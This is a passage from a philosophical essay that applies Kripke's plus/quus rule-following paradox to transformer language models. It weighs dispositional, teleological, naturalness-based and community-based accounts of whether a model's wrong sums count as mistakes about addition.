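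This requirement rules out the rock, and a film of an adding machine, which would show the same digits whatever we typed. But Chalmers found that a device that always prints 0, if fitted with a dial and a complete record of its inputs, would still count as implementing a machine that tests whether numbers are prime and then prints 0 regardless. He therefore adds that the separate parts of a program's state must correspond to separate regions of the physical system. To fake a three-part program under this stricter condition, a device would have to triple in size at every step, making it about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps.

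The conditions also make it hard for the skeptic to treat the wear on an adder's gears as a count of columns. To match the longer table, which switches to zeros after a million and one columns, each column has to add the right amount of wear regardless of what else happens. In a real machine, oil and temperature also affect the wear. If a drop of oil would have kept the adder working for another million columns, the adder doesn't realize the longer table.

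Suppose, though, that the gears wear down with perfect regularity. The device then satisfies the conditions for both tables over its first million columns, but only for the longer table over its whole life. Chalmers defines implementation over a given period and leaves open whether to make exceptions for extraordinary circumstances. So to say that the device was an adder that broke down, we have to choose the period or call the wear extraordinary, and either choice is already a judgement about malfunction.

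Chalmers grants that most physical systems implement more than one abstract machine. He sees no threat in this, because whether a system fits a particular description is still an objective matter, and few systems fit any given complex description. This is a good answer to Putnam, whose argument requires every system to fit every description, but it doesn't answer Kripke, whose argument requires only two descriptions that fit the same system and differ on which of its outputs are errors.

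A transformer realizes the finite table that lists each possible input and its output distribution. That table is the same whether we call it part of plus or part of a quus function that diverges from plus beyond the context window. Chalmers briefly discusses a similar case, a finite tree of stored answers. He says that whether such a tree realizes an unbounded machine depends on whether we let the conditions for realization fail at the tree's outer edge. He then asks whether a human being with a finite lifetime is any better off.

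### Three reasons for the answer "115"

When a language model answers "115" to "68 + 57 =", the cause may be the hardware, the random sampling of tokens, or the weights. Only some of these causes make the answer a malfunction of the computer.

A cosmic ray might flip a bit in the computer's memory and change one of the stored weights. Engineers can detect the fault by running the original file on another machine, which answers "125". They are comparing the computer with a specification, which consists of the file of weights and the program that combines them. Chip designers also intended certain circuits to add and multiply binary numbers. That intention sets a standard for the circuits but not for the plus sign in the user's question, because the chip can do all its own arithmetic correctly while the model gets 68 + 57 wrong.

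In another case, the hardware is fine, and the model gives "125" a probability of 98% and "115" a probability of 1%. The sampling program draws "115". It has worked as its designers intended, since it should draw "115" about once in a hundred times. We may still want to call the answer a slip because the model's most probable answer was "125". This standard doesn't depend on the correct sum, but it would treat a correct answer as a slip whenever the model gave a wrong one a higher probability.

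Finally, the weights themselves may make "115" the most probable answer on every machine and in every run, without any failed component or unlucky draw. Llama-3.2-1B's wrong answers to 16-digit sums were of this kind. If these answers are errors, the standard they violate has to come from outside the weights, for example from the people who built the model or the process that trained it.

### Whose intention?

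Kripke accepts that a pocket calculator adds, and that its designers' intentions explain why. He says we overlook the problem because we rarely think of a computer as an object that "just fell from the sky". *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* goes further and maintains that an intended function is part of what it is to be an artefact, so a telephone's malfunction is as real as the telephone.

The same answer is available for a small network that somebody trained to add. Nanda and colleagues wanted addition modulo 113, so an answer of 13 to 68 + 57 would have been wrong by their standard, even though they left the choice of method to the training procedure. Rivadeneira Quintero's experiment is less straightforward, since an AI agent wrote the weights. The skeptic would question whether that agent meant addition. But a person had set the agent its task, and we can appeal to his intention instead.

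Nobody programmed a general language model to add, and the engineers who wrote its training code may not have been thinking of sums, but their broader intentions could still cover them. If they wanted the model to answer questions correctly in ordinary English, where "+" stands for addition, then they wanted it to answer "125", whether or not they thought of this case. Such an intention covers every sum that people can mean, including sums too long for the model's context window.

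Other people's intentions may also determine what the network should have answered. The writers of the training text meant addition by their plus signs, but most of them had no intentions about the model. A user may tell the model to treat "+" as quus for the rest of a conversation, and "5" is then the answer she wants. Buechner asks which user of a computer gets to stipulate the function and what competence she would need, but leaves the question unanswered.

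*Computational Intention* distinguishes the content of a specification from the act of taking it as a specification. A sheet of paper that says "output the sum" sets a standard for a program only if someone holds the program to it. The skeptic's opponent also can't use intentions to explain meaning in general, because the skeptic will ask what makes something an intention to produce sums and not quums. Kripke could allow the appeal to a designer's intentions in his lecture because he was arguing that the brain has no designer whose intentions we know, not that intentions have no content.

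An intention also sets a standard for the model's work without determining what the model means. If an employer hired a clerk to add and she had somehow learned to quadd, the employer's wishes would make her answers unsatisfactory, but they wouldn't change what she meant by "+".

### Training as a source of function

Teleological theories of content try to find a standard in a system's history, without relying on anyone's intentions. On this view, a stopped heart still has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske explained representation in the same way. A toad's inner state represents flies because toads with that state caught more flies, and it misrepresents when the toad snaps at a pellet. This would solve the error problem, since what a state is for can differ from what it does.

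Burgess doubts that natural selection can provide purposes. He distinguishes function as activity from function as purpose. The inventor of the Jarvik artificial heart intended it to circulate blood, but an evolved heart has no inventor. He thinks a Darwinian can say that the heart pumps blood and that animals with good hearts tend to survive, but not that the heart is for pumping. Defenders of teleological theories reply that this history is all they mean by "for". It lets them tell a working heart from a failing one, which may be enough for the modest kind of normativity.

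*Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, extends this approach to AI systems. It uses function to explain predication, which is applying a property to something rather than merely reacting to it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as the relevant history and proposes that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. It acknowledges that mutations in evolution are random, whereas training adjusts weights in the direction of lower loss. This difference seems harmless, because the feedback still explains why the network has its weights.

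Davidson's Swampman example illustrates a surprising consequence of the theory. If lightning in a swamp happened to assemble an exact copy of a person, the copy would have no evolutionary history, and so no functions or contents. Likewise, a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights would have no standard of correctness, even though it would give the same answers. According to Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Nicholas Shea's version of the theory relaxes the demand for evolution and accepts any process that stabilizes a system's dispositions, including learning from feedback. On this version, the trained model would have a standard of correctness because of its training, but the random file still wouldn't.

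The standard depends on what the feedback measures. In pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, the loss for one token is:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

Suppose that "68 + 57 =" occurs 100 times in the training text in otherwise identical contexts, followed 97 times by "125" and three times by "115". The average loss is lowest if the model gives "125" a probability of 97% and "115" a probability of 3%. By the standard of pre-training, a perfect adder that was certain of "125" would be making a mistake, because its loss on the three misprints would be infinite.

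Williams makes the same point with capital cities. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and most people hadn't heard, "Warsaw" would be the wrong answer to a question about the capital but still the right prediction of what people write. He concludes that pre-training stabilizes a disposition to produce probable text, whether or not the text is true.

Shea's account of function suggests a reply in favor of addition. Shea holds that a frog's task is to catch flies or food, not small black things, because its ancestors kept snapping at such things because they were food. Similarly, if part of the network adds, and this lowered the loss because most printed sums are correct, then adding may be that part's function even though the whole network's function is to predict text, just as a heart's function is to pump blood, not to survive and reproduce. This reply works only if the network contains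 a part that adds.

Later training can use a better standard. Developers often ask people to compare pairs of responses, train a second network to imitate their preferences and use its scores as a reward. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's suggestion that such training requires a model to match its outputs to the state of the world. This may be too generous for long sums, since a reviewer who doesn't check the digits will reward a confident wrong answer. If the developers instead rewarded answers that agreed with a calculator, "115" would get no reward, however often it appeared in the text.

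Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model could learn the standards of some activities from text alone, such as the rules of a game from enough records of play. Their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) singles out logical connectives such as "and", whose meaning consists entirely in their relations to other expressions. "+" differs from "and" because no text includes every sum, whereas a short text can include all four combinations of true and false that "and" applies to.

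### A finite record of feedback

Barman and colleagues argue that Kripke's problem defeats any model of meaning based solely on finite past use, and a training record is also finite. Some version of quus agrees with addition on every sum in the training data. Two worlds could therefore have exactly the same training text, even if the writers meant plus in one and this quus in the other. If the network started with the same weights and saw the examples in the same order in both worlds, it would have the same losses and adjustments at every step and end with the same weights. So no fact about the losses or the adjustments could show that the network was selected for adding rather than quadding.

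General statements in the text, such as "x + 0 = x for every number x", do not settle which function the network should compute, because training uses them only as more tokens to predict. Rewarding the network for matching a calculator doesn't settle it either, because the calculator checks only finitely many answers during training. The calculator's designer may have intended addition, but that explanation appeals to intentions again.

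The best reply is that selection preserves mechanisms rather than lists of answers. Suppose training produced a part that handles each column in the same way and passes on the carry. That part lowered the loss by adding columns, and it worked the same way however many there were. A threshold at some enormous number does not help explain why training kept the part. Its function is therefore to add columns, and it malfunctions if it writes the wrong digit, even in a column far beyond the training data. There is some evidence that training can favour general mechanisms. Most of the controllers that Papazov and colleagues trained learned to add at every length tested, although a faulty adder of nearly the same size fitted all the short examples.

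The skeptic can respond that no sum beyond the threshold explains why training kept the part either. Training kept it because it succeeded on short sums, and this explanation works whether we describe the part as adding columns without limit or only up to the threshold. To prefer the description without a limit, we need to value its simplicity or naturalness, and that preference doesn't come from the feedback.

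The reply also applies only where training has produced a general mechanism, and it may not have done so in Llama-3.2-1B, because that model fails so abruptly. If the model instead relies on separate responses for numbers of different lengths, then training selected each response for the lengths at which it reduced the loss. Answering "115" to 68 + 57 can still be a malfunction, because training penalized such answers. The reply therefore still improves on plain dispositionalism, which has to count "115" as correct. But a wrong answer to a 16-digit sum may not be a malfunction at all, just as a mouse's heart transplanted into a whale would not be malfunctioning if it failed to keep the whale alive.

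## Facts outside the system: simplicity, natural functions and shared practice

Training feedback gives us no reason to prefer the simpler or more natural account of what a network's parts do, but something outside the network might. Some functions may be better candidates for being meant than others, whoever means them. Or the community that uses a word may set the standard for using it correctly.

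### Lewis on adding and quadding

The philosopher David Lewis defended the first idea in a 1983 paper, "New Work for a Theory of Universals". He argued that quadding, unlike adding, requires doing something different when the numbers get big. The speaker has no intention to treat big numbers differently, so she intends to add. Lewis called this the naive solution and thought it was correct, but only for philosophers with a theory of properties to support it.

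In Lewis's theory, some properties are more natural than others, regardless of how people classify things. Unit electric charge is perfectly natural. Adding is less natural, and quadding is less natural still because its definition needs an "or", which gives the sum if both numbers are small or 5 if they are not. Lewis concluded that quadding is "worse by a disjunction" and so a less eligible thing to intend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads him as an interpretationist. On this reading, a word has the meaning that the best interpretation of its use assigns it, and the best interpretation assigns the most natural meaning that fits the speaker's use and dispositions.

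Lewis's proposal applies even to sums too long for a transformer's context window. The model's dispositions cannot separate plus from quus for these sums, but Lewis can do so without imagining a longer window. His reasoning also seems to carry over from people to models, since no part of the model is set up to treat such sums differently.

Lewis also used natural properties to explain what makes something a law of nature. This is a reason to take them seriously as an answer to the skeptic, since he did not invent them for that purpose.

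### Objections to natural functions

Kripke objected that simplicity can't help us choose between hypotheses if there is no fact for them to be about. Lewis avoids this objection because, on his view, naturalness is part of what makes it a fact that a speaker means plus.

Burgess reports two further objections from Kripke: nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and any human measure would itself need interpreting, which threatens a circle. But Lewis's distinctions do not depend on human measures. Burgess compares them to the planes along which a crystal tends to split. A few taps on a small part of the surface cannot trace a line through the whole crystal, but they can make it split along one of these planes. Similarly, a speaker's few sums might select addition if reality already contains the division between addition and its rivals. Burgess finds no reply to this in Kripke's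 1984 lecture, and his own response is an incredulous stare.

More specifically, Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and the properties that figure in similarity and laws. Two particles with the same charge behave alike in an electric field, but it is much less clear how the triple (68, 57, 125) resembles the triple (2, 2, 4), except that both belong to addition.

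Kripke and Wright object that a speaker can tell that "125" fits what she means by "+" without surveying her past answers and inferring the best explanation of them, yet it seems she would need such an inference if simplicity or naturalness fixed her meaning. A defender of Lewis could reply that what makes something the case need not be how we know it, since people recognized water long before anyone knew that it was H2O. But speakers also have a special authority about what they mean, which they don't have about the structure of reality. If a metaphysician discovered that some quus-like function was more natural than plus and fitted our use equally well, Lewis's view would imply that we had all meant that function, whatever we had sincerely said. This objection has less force for a language model, because we already have reason to distrust what models report about their own arithmetic.

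The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two other objections to Lewis's proposal. Carla Merino-Rajme argues that even if it picks out the right function, it does not meet the normativity condition. The proposal also seems to give the speaker little say in what she means, since the structure of reality mostly determines this.

Lewis also needs to say how poorly a function can fit a model's answers and still be what the model means because it is natural. Suppose a model adds well up to 15 digits and badly after that. Plus is natural but fits the longer answers poorly, while some very unnatural function fits all the answers. If naturalness counts for enough, the model means plus and its answers that differ from plus are mistakes, which would solve the error problem. If naturalness counts for too much, the model means something even simpler, such as the function that always gives 5,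 and nearly all of its answers are mistakes. We want a weighting between these extremes, but the fact that a weighting makes the model mean plus can't be our reason for choosing it.

### Simplicity depends on the language

"Worse by a disjunction" suggests counting the clauses in a definition, but their number depends on which words we start with. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied computes addition modulo 113. In ordinary arithmetic, this function has two clauses, just as quus does:

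a + b, if the total is less than 113

a + b − 113, otherwise

On a dial with 113 positions, one clause is enough: turn the hand *a* steps and then *b* more.

We can do the same for quus. Let ⊗ stand for a function that gives 5 if both numbers are less than 57 and their sum otherwise. People whose basic signs were ⊕ (quus) and ⊗ would have to define addition like this:

x + y = x ⊕ y, if x and y are both less than 57

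x + y = x ⊗ y, otherwise

For people who take quaddition as basic, addition is the function whose definition needs an extra clause. The same is true of Goodman's "grue", which applies to things that are green before a certain date or blue after it, and "bleen", which applies to things that are blue before that date or green after it. If we start with these two words, the definition of "green" has to mention the date.

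Computer scientists have a more careful measure, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Write K_A(f) for this length in programming language A, and K_B(f) for the length in language B. If both languages can express every program, there is a number *c* such that, for every computable function *f*:

|K_A(f) − K_B(f)| ≤ c

A program in one language can begin with a translator for the other, and the translator has a fixed length. So the lengths of a function's shortest programs in the two languages can't differ by more than *c*, however complicated the function is. But this limit doesn't settle the choice between plus and quus, because a program for quus may be only a line longer than one for plus, and a translator can easily be longer than a line. In a language with ⊕ and ⊗ built in, quus has the shorter program.

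Lewis can answer that only definitions in terms of natural properties count, so definitions in the language with ⊕ and ⊗ don't. That reply is consistent, but the extra clause is then no longer evidence that quus is less natural, because we have to know which functions are natural before we can tell which language's clauses to count.

### The simplicity bias of trained networks

A large network can usually fit its training examples in many ways, yet training often produces a fairly simple function. This tendency, called simplicity bias, is one kind of inductive bias. Another comes from Abacus-style position marks, which help a network line up digits. Simplicity bias might explain why most of the controllers that Papazov and colleagues trained became correct adders.

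Such an inductive bias is a cause, and it helps to explain why training produced these weights and not others, and so why the network answers "125" to a sum it has never seen. Rather than explaining a speaker's answers, naturalness was supposed to settle which function we should judge them by.

Suppose an engineer redesigned the training procedure to favour functions with a break at 57. The new network answers "5" to 68 + 57 because of this bias. But we can't tell from the cause of the answer whether the network means quus and is right or means plus and is wrong.

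The simplicity bias also can't favor plus over a version of quus that differs from it only on inputs too long for the context window. Training selects a set of weights, and the same weights fit both functions, so the network's loss and complexity are the same whichever function it is said to compute.

What is simple for a network may also differ from what is simple for us. For a device built only from dials like those that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B, addition modulo 100 is simpler than addition without limit. If the device's measure of simplicity fixed the meaning of its "+", that "+" would stand for addition modulo 100. We could use our measure instead, but the network's bias gives us no reason to prefer it.

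### Kripke's skeptical solution

The solution Kripke offers on Wittgenstein's behalf gives up the search for a fact that fixes what an individual means. Kripke compares it to Hume's treatment of causation. Hume could find no necessary connection between a cause and its effect, so he explained how people come to speak of causes. Kripke likewise asks when people may say "Jones means addition by '+'" and what they gain by saying it.

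Other speakers may say that Jones means addition by "plus" when his answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially simple ones. His mistakes must also be of a familiar kind. If he answers "115" to 68 + 57, he has probably followed the usual procedure and forgotten to carry, but "5" would be a bizarre answer. The practice is useful because people rely on one another's answers, as when a customer who wants five apples needs a grocer who counts as she does.

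The usual objection is that this solution relies on the kind of fact it rejects. If people may say that Jones means addition only under certain conditions, then a rule governs that sentence, and the skeptic can ask what makes it this rule rather than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with a man named Glenn, who says "Let's write a fugue!" His sentence might be correct if he plans to write a fugue, or it might be correct if he plans to write a fugue before a certain date or a novel after it. Something has to rule out the second condition. Boghossian and others conclude that we cannot deny all facts about meaning and still distinguish correct from incorrect uses of "Jones means addition".

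George Wilson thinks the solution leaves room for facts about meaning. He argues that the skeptic refutes only the idea that speakers set a standard in advance by singling out a property for a word to stand for. In his view, our continued use of the word settles what we mean over time. Critics reply that this makes meaning too subjective, or that the skeptic's challenge applies to Wilson's proposal too.

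### Can people hold a language model to the practice?

Kripke's conditions mention answers and mistakes but not brains, so they don't exclude language models from the start. Capable models give the same answers to simple sums as we do. Many of the errors that Bie and colleagues found, such as a missing carry or a number shifted by a few places, are ones a person might make when adding in a hurry. Llama-3.2-1B's failure at 16 digits is stranger, because people who can add 15-digit numbers on paper can also add 16-digit ones. Qwen3-32B sometimes gave the same sum as we would but differed from us on the procedure. Whether we may say that a model means addition therefore depends on the model and on how much we care about procedure.

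But agreement can't be the only condition. A pocket calculator's answers to simple sums agree with ours more reliably than any person's do, yet we say only that it adds, not that it means addition by "+". Perhaps we attribute meaning only to those we already treat as speakers of a language.

Gubelmann proposes in *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* that a system understands a language if it meets two conditions. First, it must perform genuinely linguistic tasks at or near the human level. Translating a text correctly is such a task, but an ape pressing a button marked "banana" to get a banana is not performing one, because we can describe its success without mentioning language. Second, the system must be flexible enough to handle new texts and, with a little training, new tasks. A calculator meets neither condition. The second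 condition is based on Wittgenstein's remarks about reading. We say that a pupil can read if she gets the words right in many different texts that she can't have learned by heart.

Gubelmann wrote in late 2022, mainly about BERT, a Google language model from 2018. After four days of general training on 16 processors, BERT needed only half an hour on one processor to learn to find answers in a text. But its predictions for the missing word were almost the same in "A robin is a …" and "A robin is not a …". BERT also couldn't switch between tasks without further training. Gubelmann concluded that such models were close to understanding language but didn't yet understand it, and expected later ones to overcome these problems. Today's chatbots switch between tasks within a conversation and handle negation much better, so by this test the case that they understand language is stronger than it was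 for BERT.

The test is less helpful against the skeptic. According to Gubelmann, a pupil who can continue the series 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 correctly is following the rule, whatever goes on inside him. That is a reasonable condition for saying that he follows it, but "correctly" here means "by doubling", and every continuation he will ever write also fits other rules. Gubelmann also acknowledges that most Wittgenstein scholars may reject this account, because they think understanding involves a kind of normativity that in practice applies only to humans.

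### Trusting a machine's proof

Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, ask whether a model's agreement with us so far justifies trusting its next proof. They suppose that future models meet any standard of reliability we set, such as a perfect score on every test. A model could still have learned a concept that differs from ours in cases nobody has checked. It might treat 2 + 2 as 4 everywhere except on line 1389 of a proof, where it gives 5.

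They use quus-like functions to argue about knowledge, without claiming that the model follows this odd rule, or any rule, and without asking what fixes the meaning of its symbols. However reliable the model is, its answers give us only the kind of justification we get from a probabilistic test for prime numbers, which can make an error as unlikely as we want but is not a proof.

Mathematicians also learn from finitely many examples, but Tanswell and Berg argue that mathematicians have similar biology and culture, and that long experience shows that differences in what they learn are rare and easy to correct. They add that many solutions to the rule-following paradox rely on a community or a shared form of life, and that language models have no part in either. They also doubt that checking solves the problem. A mathematician knows roughly where colleagues tend to slip, but a model's errors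 can occur anywhere, in prose that sounds authoritative. A computer program can check a formal proof, but the translation may be wrong if a model put the proof into formal language.

Tanswell and Berg distinguish their argument from general skepticism because it relies on evidence that models do behave strangely, not just on the possibility that they might. This restriction is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim that no improvement in reliability would help. If models stopped behaving strangely, that evidence would weaken, though the difference in biology would remain. They also go too far in comparing models to an alien intelligence cut off from human experience, since models learn from an enormous record of human practice.

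### Inheriting meaning from human use

That record may be enough to give a model's words their meaning. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that names in a model's text refer to the same things as they do in ours. His argument uses Kripke's theory of names. Parents name a baby, other people learn the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to the person named. Speakers late in the chain may know almost nothing about that person. Koch imagines Martha, who first hears of Barack Obama when a conspiracy theorist tells her that he was not born in the United States. Everything she has heard about Obama is false, but if she asks who he is, her question is still about him.

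Kripke adds that a new speaker must intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark has broken the chain. Koch assumes that language models have no intentions, but he argues that the intention matters only because it keeps the new use continuous with the old. Training provides this continuity for a model, since developers build it to use words as they are used in its training text.

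Koch reports an objection by Fintan Mallory, who argues that a causal chain from the training text to the model's output is not enough, because the machine does not repeat the words intentionally. Mallory thinks that models do not produce meaningful text and that treating their output as meaningful is a useful fiction.

Jumbly Grindrod, in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees that models probably lack mental states with content but denies that this makes their output meaningless. An ant that happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned" on a beach has said nothing about Nero. Unlike the ant's marks, a model's words depend on an existing linguistic system. Grindrod applies the philosopher Gareth Evans's account of names, on which some speakers know the bearer of a name first-hand and others rely on those speakers when they use the name. A model can only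 be a user of the second kind, but such users still talk about the bearer.

If "+" works in the same way, it stands for addition in a model's answers because it stood for addition in the training text. The size of the context window and the network's method of computing don't affect what it means. The model's wrong answers to 16-digit sums are then errors about addition, just as Martha's belief is an error about Obama. Two networks with identical weights could mean different things if one learned from people who meant plus and the other from people who meant quus. Grindrod points out that a model trained on a meaningless artificial language would probably predict its next tokens well too, which suggests that we can't find the source of meaning by looking only at how well a network predicts.

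This account deals with the error problem better than dispositionalism does, but the skeptic can question it in two places. First, Koch's continuity condition requires the model to use a word in the same way as its training text, and the skeptic disputes which answer, "125" or "5", continues the same use. Second, a chain can pass on the meaning of "+" only if the people at the start of it gave it one, and they couldn't do that by pointing to the addition function the way parents point to a baby they are naming. A teacher can point to a few sums, but those fit quus too, or give a definition, but its words need a meaning of their own.

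### Communities are finite too

The community as a whole can't supply that meaning by working through all the sums. If eight billion people each did one new sum per second for a hundred years, they would complete about 2.5 × 10^19 sums, a quarter of the 10^20 pairs of numbers with at most ten digits. Computers could do far more, but only finitely many, and some quus agrees with every answer that people and their machines will ever give.

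This defeats any view on which the community's dispositions determine what "+" stands for. Such a view is dispositionalism applied to a community instead of a single speaker. But this does not defeat Kripke's skeptical solution, which never says that agreement selects an infinite function. The community may still say that any two numbers have a sum, just as it may still say that Jones means addition. But if someone asks what makes this talk refer to plus and not to a quus that differs from plus only for numbers too large for anyone to add, the skeptical solution provides no further fact.

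Koch and Grindrod need a fact that settles what the community means by "+", and Lewis's proposal could supply one. Naturalness would make the community's "+" stand for plus, and the model would inherit that meaning through its training text. The model could then mean plus despite its errors and despite the sums too long for its context window. But this combined view would still need addition to be a natural function, and Boghossian's doubt about natural functions applies to the community's use of "+" as well as to the model's.

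## Is the problem worse for transformers than for people?

Finite dispositions are a problem for individual people and communities as well as for transformers. Yet most of us are sure that people mean plus, while many doubt that a language model means anything. Finite dispositions justify this difference only if they give us more reason to doubt that a model means plus than that a person does.

### The parity argument

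There is a short argument that they don't:

1. A person has dispositions to answer only finitely many sums, and so does a transformer.
2. If this alone were enough to stop a transformer from meaning plus, it would be enough to stop a person.
3. People mean plus.
4. So this alone is not enough to stop a transformer from meaning plus.

The conclusion is weak because it removes one reason for denying that a transformer means plus without giving any reason to think that it does. A pocket calculator also has finite dispositions, and the argument doesn't show that a calculator means anything.

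Blackburn, Martin and Heil would reject the first premise for people, since they think a finite speaker can have infinitely many dispositions. Boghossian accepts it because the speaker's limits belong to her own mind. Dispositionalism might still be more plausible for people than for transformers. A dispositionalist can idealize someone who adds on paper by giving her only more time and paper, whereas a transformer that has to fit the whole sum in its window needs changes to the network itself or to the way it receives text. But this difference depends on how each one does the addition, since software can also give a transformer one column at a time, and a person who adds in her head has to remember the whole sum.

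The second premise concerns only what finite dispositions do on their own, so it would still hold if, as a critic may object, some further feature fixes what people mean. If people have this feature and transformers lack it, then people mean plus and transformers don't, even though both have finite dispositions. A critic who can say what the feature is can therefore accept the whole argument and still deny that the model means plus.

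Kripke's skeptic rejects the third premise. If he is right, nobody means plus, and transformers are no worse off than we are. On the milder view that what we mean is indeterminate, people and models may differ in degree. At one column per second and eight hours a day, a patient person could add two ten-million-digit numbers in about a year. Ignoring her mistakes, her dispositions therefore count against a quus function that departs from addition at that length, while those of a model with a one-million-token window don't, because the numbers don't fit in the window. But her dispositions also fail to exclude infinitely many other quus-like functions, and engineers could build a model with a window long enough to handle longer sums than she can.

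### Limits and mistakes

A transformer's context window has an exact length, whereas nobody can name the largest number that a given speaker could add, since it would vary with her health and patience. But the skeptic needs only an upper bound. At a digit per second, nobody could finish reading a number with more digits than there are seconds in the longest human life. The transformer's exact limit therefore only makes the first premise easier to prove.

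Barman and colleagues contrast the collapse in their models' accuracy as length increases with the gradual decline they think rule-following should produce, but they don't base this contrast on measurements of people. Even a gradual decline can end near zero. Suppose a careful adult makes a mistake in one column out of 200. She will get about 95% of ten-digit sums right, 61% of hundred-digit sums and less than 1% of thousand-digit sums. Without paper she will do much worse. Most people can add two-digit numbers in their heads, but few could add two ten-digit numbers after hearing them once.

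Human mistakes in arithmetic are often systematic, too. In the late 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton analysed schoolchildren's written arithmetic and traced many wrong answers to "bugs", faults in an otherwise orderly procedure. A common bug in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column. A child with this bug works out 52 − 38 as 26, because 5 − 3 is 2 and 8 − 2 is 6. Kurt VanLehn, who continued this research, found that bugs are often unstable, so a child may have one bug on one test and a different one on the next.

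In a passage that Boghossian quotes, Kripke describes a similar person, who regularly forgets to carry in certain circumstances even when she is well rested and in pleasant, uncluttered surroundings. Children with bugs show that the example is realistic. If dispositions fixed meaning, the child who answers 26 would be right, and a new bug next week would change what she meant by "−". So the error problem arises for people within the range of numbers they can handle, just as it does for models.

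A systematic fault can also produce the same scores as carelessness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who leaves out the carry and so answers 28 to 19 + 19. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits in a column, 55 add up to 9 or less and need no carry. If Smith never carries and the digits are random, she will get 55% of one-digit sums right, 5% of five-digit sums and 0.3% of ten-digit sums. Someone who knew how to carry but made a random mistake in 45% of columns would get the same scores on average. We would have to look at the individual answers or watch them work to find out which of them is following a faulty procedure.

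*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) applies a distinction from cognitive science between performance, how well a system does on a task, and competence, its underlying ability. A system may succeed by exploiting shallow patterns or fail for reasons unrelated to the ability, so evidence from both children and models should be treated with caution. But even if we knew everything about a child's performance and its causes, and concluded that she was competent, the skeptic would still ask what makes it a competence in adding and not in quadding.

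Perhaps human biology helps children to extend a few examples in the right way. Millière and Buckner describe a similar argument about grammar, known as the poverty of the stimulus. The sentences children hear fit many possible grammars, yet children reliably acquire the correct one, without making the mistakes we would expect from the rival grammars. Supporters conclude that innate constraints guide children. Language models learn from vastly more words than any child hears, so their success doesn't refute that conclusion.

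Arithmetic seems to be different, because children learning it do make the mistakes, or "bugs", that rival procedures would produce. Even if people had an innate preference for adding over quadding, it would explain only why they answer "125", not which function the answer is supposed to match. The same is true of a network's simplicity bias.

### Fixed weights and further correction

Developers normally leave a model's weights unchanged after training, while a speaker goes on learning. Barman and colleagues argue that other people keep correcting a speaker, whereas a benchmark only compares a model's answers with previously recorded judgments.

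A child who takes a written exam also faces a fixed list of correct answers, and users often correct a model during a conversation. More importantly, correction adds only finitely many cases, so even if a teacher corrected a speaker every day of the speaker's life, the corrections would still fit some quus-like function. Changing dispositions are also harder for a dispositionalist than fixed ones, because he has to say which changes are improvements.

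Correction matters more on the view Verheggen develops from Davidson's work, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it. She argues that a person's words can have standards of correctness only if she is aware that she might be mistaken, and that she can gain this awareness only by talking with someone else about features of a world they share. If Verheggen is right, the difference between a speaker and a model might bear on whether the model means anything, not only on our evidence. But she offers only a necessary condition and doesn't claim to have found a more basic fact that selects plus. It is also unclear whether a conversation with a chatbot could meet the condition. A user can tell the model that it has made a mistake, but if they exchange only text, they share much less of the world than two people in a room.

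### Differences in the transformer's favour

An experimenter can ask a model for 68 + 57, restore it to its exact earlier state, and ask again with one word changed. She can't do this with a person, who will remember the first question. We can therefore know a model's dispositions much better than a person's. This doesn't help against the skeptic, who has already granted us all the facts about both the model and the person.

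Engineers can also lengthen a model's context window. This bears on the skeptic's question because the dispositionalist needs to know what the system would do without its limits, and for a model he can find out by experiment. But there are several ways to lengthen the window, and he would need a reason to prefer one. He also can't rely on the fact that people chose the model's training, because teachers choose a child's exercises too, and their wishes don't determine what the child means.

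One apparent difference is that a person intends to go on in the same way as before and a model doesn't. The skeptic will ask whether she intends to go on by adding or by quadding, since "the same way" can mean either. To use her intention as an answer, we need to explain how it gets its content. Several philosophers think either that something about people other than their dispositions can explain this, or that it needs no explanation.

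### If meaning is a further fact

Someone who is certain that she means plus and nothing else can argue from Boghossian's conclusion that if naturalistic facts alone would leave her meaning indeterminate, something else must help to fix it. Boghossian is sympathetic to this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that the contents of thoughts are irreducible, meaning that we can't explain them in terms of anything more basic, but he finds the same claim implausible for the meanings of words.

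Boghossian also has an argument against identifying meaning with dispositions that doesn't depend on finitude. Suppose a speaker sees 68 + 57 and is disposed to say "125", but keeps quiet. Boghossian thinks she has this disposition partly because she means plus by "+". Nothing can explain itself, so meaning plus can't be the same thing as having the disposition. A model's weights explain why it is disposed to answer "125", just as the state of the speaker's brain explains her disposition. If the explanation from her brain leaves room for one in terms of what she means, then the explanation from the weights leaves room for one in terms of what the model means.

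The philosopher Scott Soames doubts that the skeptic has shown that meaning is anything beyond the naturalistic facts. As Boghossian reports, Soames accepts that we can't work out what a speaker means just by reflecting on these facts, but he thinks they might still fix her meaning in a way that we could discover only by investigation, as chemists discovered that water is H2O. Boghossian replies with the finitude argument, because investigation can't uncover dispositions that the speaker doesn't have.

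Neither position excludes a machine. If Soames is right, naturalistic facts about a transformer might fix what it means, in a way nobody has discovered. If meaning is a further fact, the physical facts don't settle whether a transformer or a person means plus. To conclude that people have the further fact and models lack it, we would have to assume that it accompanies brains and not computers. Boghossian's reason for rejecting ideal conditions suggests that we should be careful about this assumption, since he insists that creatures with all sorts of minds could mean addition.

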